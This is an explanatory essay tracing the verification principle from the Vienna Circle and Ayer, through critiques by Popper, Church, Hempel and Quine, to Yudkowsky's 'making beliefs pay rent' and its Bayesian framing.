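# The verification principle, from logical positivism to "beliefs must pay rent"

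## The Vienna Circle and Ayer: meaning as verifiability, 1924 to 1936

The verification principle is the doctrine that a sentence has cognitive meaning only if it is analytic or experience could verify it. A sentence with cognitive meaning is true or false, unlike one that only vents a feeling or gives an order. An analytic sentence, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of its logical form or the meanings of its words. A group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians in Vienna worked the principle out in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and the English philosopher A. J. Ayer made it famous with his book *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to Passmore's *Logical Positivism* (1967), Albert Blumberg and Herbert Feigl named their wider position "logical positivism" in 1931.

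### The Circle and its sources

The Vienna Circle formed in the early 1920s around Moritz Schlick, who had come from Kiel to take a chair of philosophy at the University of Vienna. Ayer tells its history in his introduction to *Logical Positivism* (1959), an anthology of the movement's papers. Its members included the philosophers Rudolf Carnap, Otto Neurath and Friedrich Waismann and the mathematicians Hans Hahn and Kurt Gödel. At first it was more of a club than a movement. Then in 1929 Carnap, Neurath and Hahn wrote a manifesto, and the club began to resemble a political party, with congresses, a journal and its own series of books. It soon broke up as Hahn died in 1934, a deranged student shot and killed Schlick in 1936, and the Nazis drove most of the others into exile.

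The Vienna Circle opposed metaphysics, by which it meant claims about a reality beyond the reach of the senses. The targets of its manifesto, which Norton (2022) quotes at length in *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism*, include scholastic philosophy, German idealism and "the hidden metaphysics of Kantian and modern apriorism", the view that reason alone can establish facts about the world. Carnap listed words that he thought had no meaning, including "the Absolute", "the Unconditioned" and "thing in itself". He also criticized a lecture by Martin Heidegger that contains the sentence "The Nothing itself nothings". He objected that such sentences assert nothing and so are neither true nor false.

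David Hume had anticipated much of this in the eighteenth century. He proposed asking of any book whether it contained reasoning about quantity or number, or reasoning from experience about matters of fact. If it contained neither, he advised readers to "commit it then to the flames". The Circle kept Hume's two classes but charged that metaphysical sentences, which belonged to neither, were meaningless. As Ayer pointed out, a metaphysician who has no evidence might still be right by luck. That possibility disappears if his sentence has no meaning, because it then makes no claim that could be true.

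The logic came from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). Wittgenstein never joined the Circle, though he stayed close to Schlick and Waismann. In the book he treated meaningful statements as compounds of elementary ones, built with "and" and "not". Truth and falsehood can be assigned to *n* elementary statements in 2ⁿ ways, and the meaning of a compound lies in which of these assignments make it true. "*p* or *q*" is true under three of the four assignments for *p* and *q*, and false only when both are false. A tautology is true under every assignment, so it carries no information. For example, someone told that lions either are or are not carnivorous learns nothing about lions.

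The Circle put logic and mathematics in this class. Empiricists had long struggled to explain how arithmetic could be certain if all knowledge comes from experience, and this removed the difficulty. Wittgenstein had not specified what his elementary statements were. His readers in Vienna took them to be observation statements, which report what a person can directly observe. This turned a theory of logical structure into a test of whether a statement is meaningful.

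### The principle and two ways of taking it

Under Ayer's test, a sentence is factually significant to a person if and only if he knows "what observations would lead him, under certain conditions, to accept the proposition" as true or reject it as false. Ayer called any other sentence a "pseudo-proposition" unless it was a tautology, even if it looked grammatical. Four examples show how the test classifies sentences.

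| Sentence | What would decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "This rod is 2.03 metres long" | A tape measure | Factual |
| "There is no largest prime number" | A proof from the definitions | Analytic |
| "The Absolute is perfect" | No observation, and no proof from definitions | No cognitive meaning |
| "Stealing is wrong" | Observation can establish the theft but not the wrongness | No cognitive meaning, on Ayer's analysis |

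"The Absolute" was the idealists' term for reality taken as a single whole. Ayer's own example was a remark he said he had picked at random from F. H. Bradley's *Appearance and Reality*, that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". He allowed that Bradley might have been using English words in some private way that would make the remark testable, but held that Bradley had communicated nothing until he explained how to test it.

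The verdict of meaninglessness covers only cognitive meaning. Uebel (2019) stresses this in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, against critics who think the Circle dismissed poetry and feeling along with metaphysics. Even Carnap conceded that metaphysical writing has a kind of content, since it expresses an attitude.

Uebel's main point is that "verificationism" covers two theses. The first is that verifiability distinguishes sense from nonsense, and Carnap proposed a formal version of it in 1928. The second is that "the meaning of a sentence is the method of its verification", as Waismann put it in print in 1930. Wittgenstein had presented this idea to Waismann and Schlick in conversation in December 1929. Members of the Circle often credited this second thesis to the *Tractatus*. Uebel thinks this is a mistake, because in that book the meaning of a sentence depends on the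 conditions under which it is true, not on how someone finds out whether it is true.

Anyone who identifies meaning with verification must also accept verifiability as a test of whether a sentence has meaning, but one can accept the test without identifying the two. For example, blood on Jack's jacket is evidence for "Jack was the murderer", so the sentence is testable, yet it does not mean, even in part, that there was blood on his jacket. To show that a sentence has meaning, it is enough to find some observation that would count for or against it. Saying what it means is far more ambitious on Waismann's formula, because it requires the necessary and sufficient conditions for verifying the sentence and a way to distinguish them from mere evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer later admitted that he had been vague about whether he was defending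 a test of meaningfulness or an account of meaning.

### Verifiable in principle

The Circle required only that verification be possible, not that anyone had carried it out. *Logical Positivism* (Blumberg and Feigl, 1931), one of the first accounts of the movement in English, addresses what "possible" means in reply to the objection that the sciences themselves contain assertions that nobody can verify.

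They distinguished three kinds of impossibility. In the first, people lack the instruments to verify a statement, as they did in 1931 for statements about the far side of the moon. (Schlick and Ayer used the same example. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.) In the second, the statement contradicts the laws of nature accepted at the time, and their example was a perpetual motion machine. In the third, verification is impossible "theoretically as well as practically", because the sentence contains undefined terms or contradictions, or mixes logical types, for example by ascribing a colour to a number. Only the third kind makes a statement meaningless. Their examples of the meaningless included Kant's thing-in-itself, the dispute between realism and idealism and, more surprisingly, assertions about the "mental states" of others.

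To illustrate the boundary, Schlick's essay "Positivism and Realism", reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, imagines someone who holds that inside every electron there is a nucleus which never has any external effect. By the speaker's own account, nothing would be different if the nucleus were missing. Better instruments would not help, because the description of the nucleus excludes every observation that could bear on it. By contrast, Schlick thought the claim that there is a 3,000-metre mountain on the far side of the moon would keep its meaning even if scientists knew for certain that no one would ever get there.

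A perpetual motion machine would break a law of nature, but if one existed, anybody could watch it run. The Circle had no common view on statements that the laws of nature make impossible to check. Schlick asked only that verification be logically conceivable, whereas Carnap wanted it to be possible under the laws of nature. Both agreed that "rivers flow uphill" is meaningful. Schlick also thought it meaningful to say that he would survive his own death, since he could verify it by waiting, but Uebel thinks it highly unlikely that Carnap would have agreed.

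Members of the Circle also disagreed about laws of nature. Schlick and Waismann, following Wittgenstein, held that a genuine statement must be open to conclusive verification. But no finite number of observations can establish that every metal expands when heated. Schlick therefore treated laws as instructions for forming statements, rather than as statements themselves. Carnap gave up the strict requirement in about 1931 and counted universal laws as meaningful if observable consequences follow from them, a first step towards his later preference for "confirmation" over verification.

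Neurath's quarrel with Schlick went deeper, because it concerned the observation statements on which all the rest depended. Neurath denied that anyone can compare a sentence with reality. He held that scientists compare sentences with other sentences and may revise any of them, including observation reports, like sailors who have to repair their ship at sea. Schlick replied that consistency is not enough, since a fairy tale can be consistent, and that the basic reports must agree with the facts. Schlick and Ayer took Neurath to be defining truth, which Uebel denies. Even on Uebel's reading, Neurath left the principle without a fixed set of observations to rest on.

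### Ayer's version

Gilbert Ryle, Ayer's tutor at Oxford, suggested that he go to Vienna and bring home the Circle's latest results. Ayer sat in on its meetings between January and March 1933, as did the American logician W. V. O. Quine. Carnap had already left for Prague. Ayer's German was uncertain, and he wrote to Ryle that he had got "very little out of them all". He still drew on the visit for a book, which he finished in 1935 and published the following year.

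Ayer's chief amendment was to the meaning of "verifiable". A proposition is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish its truth conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Ayer rejected the strong sense as a test of meaning because it would rule out "arsenic is poisonous" and most statements about history, along with metaphysical claims about the Absolute. In fact it would rule out every statement except tautologies, since he held that no other statement is ever more than probable. Schlick had treated laws as an important kind of nonsense, but Ayer thought the word "important" was only a hedge. His test for any supposed statement of fact was therefore, "Would any observations be relevant to the determination of its truth or falsehood?"

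He also gave the weak test a logical form. A statement *S* is factual if there are other premises *P* and an observation statement *O* such that

*S* and *P* together entail *O*, but *P* alone does not entail *O*.

Let *S* be "arsenic makes every mouse that eats it ill" and *P* be "this mouse has eaten arsenic". Together they entail that the mouse will be ill. *P* alone does not entail this, so *S* passes. The definition failed because it lets in any sentence, but Ayer used the idea behind it a good deal.

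Most of that work consisted of dismissing metaphysical claims as meaningless. Suppose that experts disagree over whether Goya painted a certain picture. They can look for evidence in the brushwork, contemporary records and signs of forgery. But if they take up philosophy, and one maintains that the picture is a set of ideas in God's mind while another insists that it is objectively real, no further examination of the picture could favour either view. Ayer thought that people fall into such disputes because grammar misleads them. "Martyrs exist" has the same form as "martyrs suffer", so people easily suppose that existing is something martyrs do, and then start asking about the nature of Being. He treated "God exists" in the same way, at least where "God" refers to a being beyond all experience. On this view the sentence is neither true nor false, and the same applies to the atheist's denial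 of it.

Ethics was harder for Ayer, since hardly anyone thinks that "stealing is wrong" is a grammatical muddle. His answer was emotivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings and do not state facts. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" asserts no more than "You stole that money", and the added words work like a tone of horror. The general judgement that stealing money is wrong amounts to "Stealing money!!" Ayer distinguished this from the view that the speaker is *reporting* disapproval, because such a report would be true or false and anyone could in principle check it. G. E. Moore had objected that theories of the reporting kind make moral disagreement impossible. Ayer accepted that consequence for his own theory. He replied that when people seem to argue about values they are really arguing about facts, such as motives and effects, and that they resort to abuse when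 they have no more facts to argue about.

Ayer needed more than the verification principle to reach emotivism. If "right" simply meant "productive of the most happiness", moral judgements would be empirical claims and would pass the test of verifiability. He rejected that definition on the ground that a person can say without contradicting himself that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the greatest happiness. A reader who finds this argument weak can accept the verification principle and still reject emotivism.

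Ayer relied on the more ambitious thesis, that the method of verification gives the meaning, in his account of the past and of other minds. He wrote that every factual statement is "a rule for the anticipation of future experience", and he applied this even to history. On his view, a statement about the past predicts the experiences that would ordinarily count as verifying it, such as what a historian will find in the records. He saw nothing "excessively paradoxical" in this, and suspected his opponents of believing that the past is somehow still there for statements to correspond to.

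The usual argument for other minds is by analogy: other bodies behave much as mine does, so they probably have experiences like mine. Ayer rejected it because "no argument can render probable a completely unverifiable hypothesis". If other people's experiences could not be observed at all, talk of them would be as meaningless as talk of the Absolute. He concluded that they must be observable, and that statements about another person's experiences must concern that person's actual and possible behaviour. On this view, to call something conscious is to say that it would pass every test for consciousness. He treated statements about his own experiences differently, taking statements about his own pain to refer to the pain itself. He also interpreted other people's statements about their own pain this way, which he later acknowledged was inconsistent with the rest of his account.

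## How the principle failed: Popper, Church, Hempel and Quine, 1934 to 1951

### Universal laws and Popper's alternative

Schlick had accepted that if a genuine statement must be conclusively verifiable, then laws of nature are not statements. Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher who knew members of the Circle but stood outside it, treated this as a refutation of the requirement in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). The Circle wanted a test that would separate physics from talk of the Absolute, but this one excluded the laws of physics too. Popper complained that positivists, "in their anxiety to annihilate metaphysics, annihilate natural science along with it".

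Popper based his alternative on the fact that a single black swan entails that not all swans are white, while no number of white swans entails that all of them are. He therefore proposed to call a theory scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property known as falsifiability. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. Popper also thought that a law is more informative the more it rules out.

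Popper offered falsifiability as a "criterion of demarcation", which marks off empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. In a note to a later edition he called it "a sheer myth" that he had ever proposed it as a criterion of meaning, since falsifiability separates two kinds of perfectly meaningful statement. This fits the 1934 text, where he wrote that some metaphysical ideas, such as speculative atomism, had helped science.

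Popper also anticipated the objection that a scientist can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption made up for the purpose, redefining a term, or refusing to accept a conflicting observation. He admitted that logic permits all of this, but replied that the scientific method includes a rule against such rescues. Whether a theory counts as scientific therefore depends on how its supporters behave as well as on its logical form.

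Many critics took falsifiability for a test of meaning anyway. In *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950), Carl Hempel, himself a logical empiricist, surveyed his own side's failures and examined whether falsifiability could serve as such a test. He counted a sentence as completely verifiable if it follows from some finite, consistent set of observation statements, and as completely falsifiable if its denial does. Neither property picks out the sentences an empiricist would want to call meaningful.

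| Sentence | Completely verifiable? | Completely falsifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| "All swans are white" | No | Yes |
| "There is at least one unicorn" | Yes | No |
| "Every substance has a solvent" | No | No |
| "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect" | No | Yes |

One sighting would show that a unicorn exists, but no finite search can show that none does, because there is always somewhere else to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists this among Popper's reasons for rejecting verifiability, since that test would make the unicorn claim scientific. The sentence about solvents fails both tests because it combines "every" with "some". A chemist would have to examine every substance to verify it, and to refute it he would have to try every possible solvent on a substance and find that none dissolves it. John Watkins discussed such statements in *Between Analytic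 and Empirical* and pointed out that a very few instances may seem a triumph for a doctrine that nothing could ever refute.

Denials are a worse problem for falsifiability as a test of meaning. "There are no unicorns" is falsifiable and "There is at least one unicorn" is not, so a meaningful sentence would have a meaningless denial. But a sentence with cognitive meaning is true or false, and if it is false, its denial is true. Hempel did not think either criterion was worth giving up this principle of logic. Popper's use of falsifiability avoids the problem. He has to say the claim that unicorns exist is not scientific, which is odd, but he can still call it true or false.

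The last row of the table is a problem for Popper too. A black swan refutes the whole conjunction, so the conjunction counts as scientific even though half of it is a remark about the Absolute. Hempel later withdrew this objection to falsifiability as a test of meaning, because the rules of logic for "and" apply only to statements. If the second half is nonsense, nobody can infer anything from the whole. Popper cannot use this defence, because he accepted that metaphysical sentences are true or false.

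### Ayer's definitions and Church's proof

Under Ayer's 1936 definition, a sentence *S* is meaningful if *S* and some premises *P* together entail an observation statement that *P* alone does not. His mistake was to put no limit on *P*. Let *S* be "The Absolute is perfect" and let *P* be "If the Absolute is perfect, then this apple is red". Together they entail that the apple is red, and *P* alone does not, so *S* counts as meaningful. The same construction works for any sentence.

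Ayer acknowledged this in the second edition of his book, in 1946, and printed a repair in two parts:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if it entails a new observation statement when combined with other observation statements that do not entail the new one by themselves.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if, combined with certain other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

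The second part excludes the premise "If the Absolute is perfect, then this apple is red", because getting an observation from it requires assuming that the Absolute is perfect, which is the sentence under test.

The repair lasted three years. The American logician Alonzo Church reviewed the new edition for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, and in two pages Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, showed that it was no better than the first. His proof needs three observation statements, none of which entails another, and any sentence *S*:

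- *O*₁: "This apple is red."
- *O*₂: "This table is wet."
- *O*₃: "This cat is black."
- *S*: "The Absolute is perfect."

Church combined them into a sentence *D*: (not-*O*₁ and *O*₂) or (*O*₃ and not-*S*). In words, either the apple is not red and the table is wet, or the cat is black and the Absolute is not perfect.

1. Suppose that *D* is true and the apple is red. Then the first half of *D* is false, so the second half is true and the cat is black. "This apple is red" does not entail this by itself, so *D* is directly verifiable.
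2. Suppose that *D* is true and the Absolute is perfect. Then the second half of *D* is false, so the first half is true and the table is wet. Step 1 makes *D* a permitted premise. "The Absolute is perfect" is therefore indirectly verifiable, unless *D* entails on its own that the table is wet.
3. Suppose that *D* does entail this on its own. Then the second half of *D* must entail it too, which means that "This cat is black" and "The Absolute is not perfect" together entail that the table is wet. The cat's being black does not entail it, so "The Absolute is not perfect" is directly verifiable.

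For any sentence, either it or its denial passes Ayer's test. Since a sentence has cognitive meaning if its denial does, Ayer's definition again excluded nothing. Hempel added a simpler counterexample. "Arsenic is poisonous and the Absolute is perfect" passes because it entails everything that "Arsenic is poisonous" entails.

These arguments defeat Ayer's definition of relevance, but Church's proof convinces nobody that a wet table is evidence about the Absolute. The definition fails because it relies on entailment, and anybody can connect two unrelated sentences by putting "or" or "if" between them. A better definition might still exist, and philosophers went on looking for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to Crispin Wright's 1986 paper and his 1989 paper, "The Verification Principle: Another Puncture – Another Patch", for the later attacks and adjustments. More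 recently, *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, Lutz's doctoral thesis, worked through a long series of such criteria.

One recent defence of the principle gives up this search. *The Many Flaws of Anti-Verificationism* (2018), a chapter drafted for the book *Philosophical Semantics*, blames the Vienna Circle for starting with a formal version of Wittgenstein's idea, and argues that an intuitive understanding of verifiability can survive the usual objections. This diagnosis fits what happened to Ayer. But the Circle wanted a definition so that it could prove people wrong who were sure their sentences made sense, and someone like Bradley has no reason to accept another person's intuition that his do not.

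### Testing words instead of sentences

More than a decade before Church's review, Carnap had completed his move from verification to confirmation in "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37). He called a sentence confirmable if observations could support it, and testable if people also know how to bring those observations about. He regarded this as a modification of the Circle's position, not a surrender. Popper recorded that Carnap had by then admitted the mistake about laws, citing Popper's criticism, and had come to call laws "essential" to science.

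Carnap's other problem was that many scientific words are hard to define in terms of what people observe. Hempel explained this with temperature. Suppose "this stone has a temperature of 20 degrees" means "if a thermometer is touching this stone, it reads 20". In standard logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So by this definition, a stone that no thermometer is touching has a temperature of 20 degrees, and also of 300 degrees. Carnap's solution was to put the condition first, as in "if a thermometer is touching an object, then the object has a temperature of 20 degrees if and only if the thermometer reads 20". He called this a "reduction sentence". It leaves open what "temperature" means for objects that no thermometer is touching, and scientists can fill in more of the meaning by adding reduction sentences for other instruments.

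By 1950 Hempel thought it "useless to continue the search" for a test based on what individual sentences entail, and he built on Carnap's approach. He proposed that a sentence has cognitive meaning if and only if it is translatable into an "empiricist language", a language whose vocabulary connects with observation in approved ways. This blocks Church's proof, because a language with no word for the Absolute cannot express *D*. But Hempel doubted that even reduction sentences could introduce terms such as "electric field". Such terms get their meaning from a whole theory, some of whose consequences scientists can translate into observable terms. To count modern physics as meaningful, he therefore had to consider the theory as well as the sentence.

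### Does the principle pass its own test?

The verification principle would seem to have no cognitive meaning by its own standard, because it does not report anything anyone has observed and does not seem to be true by the meanings of its words. Hempel raised this objection and took it seriously.

He had less patience with Bertrand Russell's similar remark that "a proposition is verifiable" is itself unverifiable. Russell took "verifiable" to mean that the verifying events actually occur, which nobody could establish without already knowing whether the proposition is true. The Circle had asked only whether such events are conceivable. Whether some set of observation statements would entail a given sentence is a question of logic, so on Hempel's account the answer is analytic or self-contradictory, and the principle permits both kinds of statement.

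He answered that the principle is "a linguistic proposal which itself is neither true nor false". It replaces the vague notion of an intelligible assertion with a more exact one. Such a proposal is not arbitrary, because it must agree reasonably closely with the judgements people already make, so a version that excluded statements about the past would be a bad one. It must also contribute to a consistent general theory of knowledge.

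This reply removes the contradiction, since a proposal does not have to be verifiable, but it also takes away much of the principle's force. Ayer had announced that metaphysicians say nothing. If the principle is a proposal, he was recommending a use of "meaningful" under which they say nothing, and they are free to decline it. Popper had seen this in 1934, when he observed that calling metaphysics meaningless is trivial if "meaningless" just means "not belonging to empirical science", because most people define metaphysics as non-empirical. He described his own criterion as a proposal too, and admitted that value judgements had guided him. This did little to weaken his position, since he was not using the criterion to accuse anybody of talking nonsense.

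### Quine's two dogmas

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine attacked both halves of the principle's division between analytic sentences and ones that experience can test. The first "dogma" is that statements true by meaning differ sharply from statements true because of facts. The second is reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one phrased in terms of immediate experience.

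Quine accepted "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". His objection concerned "No bachelor is married". Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns this into a truth of logic, but only because the two expressions mean the same, and he asked what sameness of meaning is. A dictionary can't answer that, because its compiler is reporting how people already use the words. One proposal is that two expressions mean the same if replacing one with the other never makes a true sentence false. But if "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals, as they may well be, they pass this test in simple languages without meaning the same. Adding "necessarily" to the language removes the counterexample, but "necessarily" has to mean "analytically" here, so the explanation is circular.

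Quine was also unconvinced by Carnap's artificial languages, which come with explicit lists of "semantical rules". He objected that such a list can specify which sentences are analytic in one language without explaining what it means for a sentence to be analytic. Quine did not know whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and he thought the problem was the word "analytic", not his understanding of "green".

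H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people who learn the analytic-synthetic distinction agree on how to apply it to new sentences, which would be strange if there were nothing to distinguish. Many useful words also lack a non-circular definition. This is a fair answer to the first half of Quine's paper, but it does not affect the second half, which is about testing.

If two statements mean the same whenever the same experiences would confirm them, the verification theory explains sameness of meaning, and analyticity can be defended. Quine objected that individual statements do not have their own sets of confirming experiences. In his words, they "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". This view is now called confirmation holism.

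One of Hempel's examples shows what it means in practice. A researcher holds that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped and predicts that rods will appear when she looks at a patient's sputum under the microscope. She sees none. Her prediction also depended on the theory of how microscopes work, and on more ordinary assumptions, for instance that she has the right sample, that the sample contains the bacteria and that the lens is in focus. If *H* is her hypothesis, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the other assumptions and *O* is the prediction, the logic is as follows:

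*H* and *A*₁ and ... and *A*ₙ together entail *O*. *O* is false. So at least one of *H*, *A*₁, ..., *A*ₙ is false.

Logic does not determine which belief she should revise. She will no doubt check the focus before she revises her beliefs about bacteria, but Quine attributed this to a preference for simplicity and for disturbing the rest of her beliefs as little as possible. A person can hold any statement true "come what may" by revising other beliefs, if necessary by claiming to have hallucinated. Any statement can also be revised. Some physicists and philosophers had even proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics.

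Unlike Church's proof, Quine's argument challenges the idea behind the principle. If Quine is right, no statement can be verified on its own, so a statement's meaning cannot be its method of verification. A test that sorts sentences into sense and nonsense one by one fails for the same reason. Quine accepted that this blurs the boundary between science and metaphysics. He said that he believed in physical objects and not in Homer's gods, but that as far as knowledge goes the two differ only in degree. People posit both to make sense of experience, and positing physical objects has worked better.

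Part of Ayer's position is compatible with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he had already accepted in 1936 that experience tests a theory as a whole and that scientists have some latitude in choosing what to revise. Quine allowed that some statements are more closely tied to particular experiences than others. Someone who walked down Elm Street and saw no brick houses could easily give up the belief that there are brick houses there, and hardly any other belief. So it still makes sense to ask what observation would change a person's mind about a claim. The answer will depend on what else that person believes, and the lack of an answer does not show that the claim is nonsense.

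### Later verdicts

When Ayer reprinted Hempel's article in 1959, Hempel added some second thoughts. He no longer trusted the notion of translation into an empiricist language, and he had come to think that cognitive significance belongs to systems of sentences, roughly to whole theories. Even for systems, he doubted that a sharp line between the significant and the meaningless was worth drawing. He suggested comparing theories by degree, such as by how simple they are, how much they explain and predict, and how well the evidence supports them.

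In a conversation printed in Magee (1978), the broadcaster Bryan Magee asked Ayer what the main defects of logical positivism had been. Ayer answered that the most important was "that nearly all of it was false". The New World's *Everyday philosophy the world according to AJ Ayer* dates the exchange to 1976 and presents it as a judgement on *Language, Truth and Logic*, but in the transcript Magee's question is about the whole movement. Ayer said he had tried several times to formulate the verification principle and had "always let in either too little or too much". He now thought that his accounts of the past and of other minds were wrong, and he doubted that mathematics is true by convention. He wanted to keep some form of the distinction between analytic and other statements, though it was less clear-cut than he had once believed. Only his theory of ethics still seemed to him to be along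 the right lines.

Ayer also told Magee that positivism had been "true in spirit". He borrowed a phrase from the American pragmatist William James, who used to ask for the "cash value" of a statement. Ayer said the early positivists had tried to keep to a gold standard, under which a speaker could exchange every statement for observations. He now thought that there was not enough gold for that, but that the currency still needed some backing. When someone makes an assertion, he said, it is still important to ask how one would test it.

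## Yudkowsky's test of anticipated experience, from 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, has brought much the same advice as Ayer's to a large readership online. His essays on reasoning, most of which he wrote between 2006 and 2009, became the founding texts of the discussion site LessWrong. One of the best known, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), tells readers to ask what each belief leads them to expect, and to give it up if the answer is nothing.

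### Beliefs that pay rent

The essay opens with the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says it does, because it makes vibrations in the air, and another says it doesn't, because no brain processes them. Yudkowsky supposes that they leave a sound recorder next to the tree, or attach an electroencephalograph to any brain they like. Both would expect the same recording and the same traces, so they disagree only about the word "sound", even though they think they disagree about the forest.

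In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky tried to explain why such a question still feels open when everyone agrees on the facts. He imagines a mind that stores a category as a central node connected to nodes for properties such as colour, shape and texture. This lets the mind quickly guess an object's shape from its colour. But the central node's value can remain undetermined after the mind has observed every property, and the person experiences this as a further question about what the object really is. Vibrations and hearing usually occur together, but a tree that falls unheard produces only the vibrations.

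It is tempting to conclude that a legitimate belief is nothing more than an expectation of some experience. Yudkowsky rejects this, because the world contains a great deal that nobody senses directly, such as the atoms in a brick. People also need beliefs about unseen things in order to predict what they will see. Suppose that a man drops a bowling ball off a tall building, next to a clock with a ticking second hand, and wants to know where the hand will be when he hears the crash. He believes that the building is about 120 metres high and that gravity is 9.8 metres per second per second. Neither belief describes an experience, but together they lead to one. In *t* seconds a ball falls ½*gt*² metres, so

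*t* = √(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds.

If the hand is on the 12 when he lets go, he should expect to see it on the 1 when he hears the crash. Air resistance and the sound's trip back up add about half a second, too little to move the hand to the next mark. If he thought the building was only 80 metres high, he would expect the crash about a second sooner. His belief about the height therefore pays rent, though only in combination with other beliefs, as confirmation holism implies.

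Other beliefs have no such connection to experience. Yudkowsky imagines an English professor who teaches that the writer Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", as shown by the "alienated resublimation" of his books. The professor can say only that resublimation is typical of retropositional authors. A student can learn both terms and pass the quiz without knowing what to expect from the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect to one another but not to any expected observation.

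In an earlier version the terms were "post-utopian" and "colonial alienation", and a reader objected that "post-utopian" does give one something to expect: flawed characters and idealistic projects that fail, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the word as a stand-in for literary terms that really are empty. Even so, the objection shows that a critic can draw expectations from the same words that a student repeats without expecting anything. Ayer's test also depended on the person, but he used it to judge the sentences themselves.

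Yudkowsky's example of a belief that only seems to connect with experience is phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought caused fire. He says people could use it to explain any fire they had already seen, but not to make predictions. This is unfair to the history. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off phlogiston, which suggests that they should get lighter. Metals get heavier when they burn, and this became a problem for the theory. His criticism does fit the chemists who then suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, since a substance whose weight can be positive or negative is compatible with any result.

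For this reason Yudkowsky thinks it is even better to ask what a belief forbids. Some biologists and philosophers once credited living things with an *élan vital*, or vital force. If this force would not prevent anything from happening, believing in it does not help anyone predict what will happen. Yudkowsky advises people to "evict" a belief that stops paying rent. This is milder than Ayer's verdict, because a person can give up the belief without concluding that the words had no meaning.

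Some readers asked why beliefs should have to predict anything, since a belief might also be useful because it comforts the person who holds it or makes people like him. Even the student who repeats "retropositional" gets his marks. But these benefits of holding a belief have no bearing on whether it is true. "People who believe in an afterlife are happier" is a prediction about believers that a survey could test, and a favourable result would not be evidence of an afterlife. Yudkowsky's rule is for people who want accurate beliefs, and persuading someone who would rather have comforting ones would take a different argument.

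### The rule in Bayesian terms

Yudkowsky is a Bayesian, which means that he treats belief as a matter of degree and uses Bayes's theorem to work out how far evidence should change it. For two rival hypotheses the theorem takes a simple form:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that either Wilkinsen or a rival wrote an anonymous novel, and that a reader puts the odds on Wilkinsen at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She finds that the story takes place in London. Both men set 30% of their novels there, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Then she comes to a shipwreck. Shipwrecks occur in 60% of Wilkinsen's novels and 10% of his rival's, so the ratio is 6 and the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

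Being told that Wilkinsen is retropositional would not change any of these percentages. If a hypothesis and its denial give the same probability to everything a person might observe, the ratio is always 1 and no evidence can change the odds. The advice to ask what a belief forbids also has a mathematical basis. The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, so a hypothesis can make some outcomes more probable only by making others less probable. Popper's falsification is the extreme case, in which a hypothesis gives an outcome a probability of 0 and the outcome then occurs.

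A likelihood ratio of 1 does not show that two hypotheses mean the same thing. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses cosmological theories that describe a universe so large and random that every possible human observation almost certainly occurs somewhere in it, if only because molecules in a cloud of gas happen to form a brain. All these theories imply that somebody almost certainly makes any given observation, so the fact that somebody makes it is no reason to prefer one theory over another. Bostrom presents this as a problem for cosmology, which he could not have done if the theories all meant the same thing.

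### Why an extra law costs more than an extra galaxy

Yudkowsky discussed things that can never be observed in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008). He imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, towards one of the great empty regions between clusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth again. Even aliens who caught it could not report back to us. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to conclude that the photon then ceases to exist. Its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy, and something would have to detect when it was out of reach.

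He then had to explain why this does not permit belief in any invisible thing one likes. Occam's razor is the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. If it counted against every extra photon, star or galaxy, people would have been wrong to follow it each time the universe turned out to be bigger than they thought. Yudkowsky prefers a version called Solomonoff induction, which measures a theory's complexity by the length of the computer program needed to simulate it, regardless of how much memory the program uses. A program that describes how matter behaves in one galaxy will do for a billion more, so the extra galaxies do not make the theory more complex.

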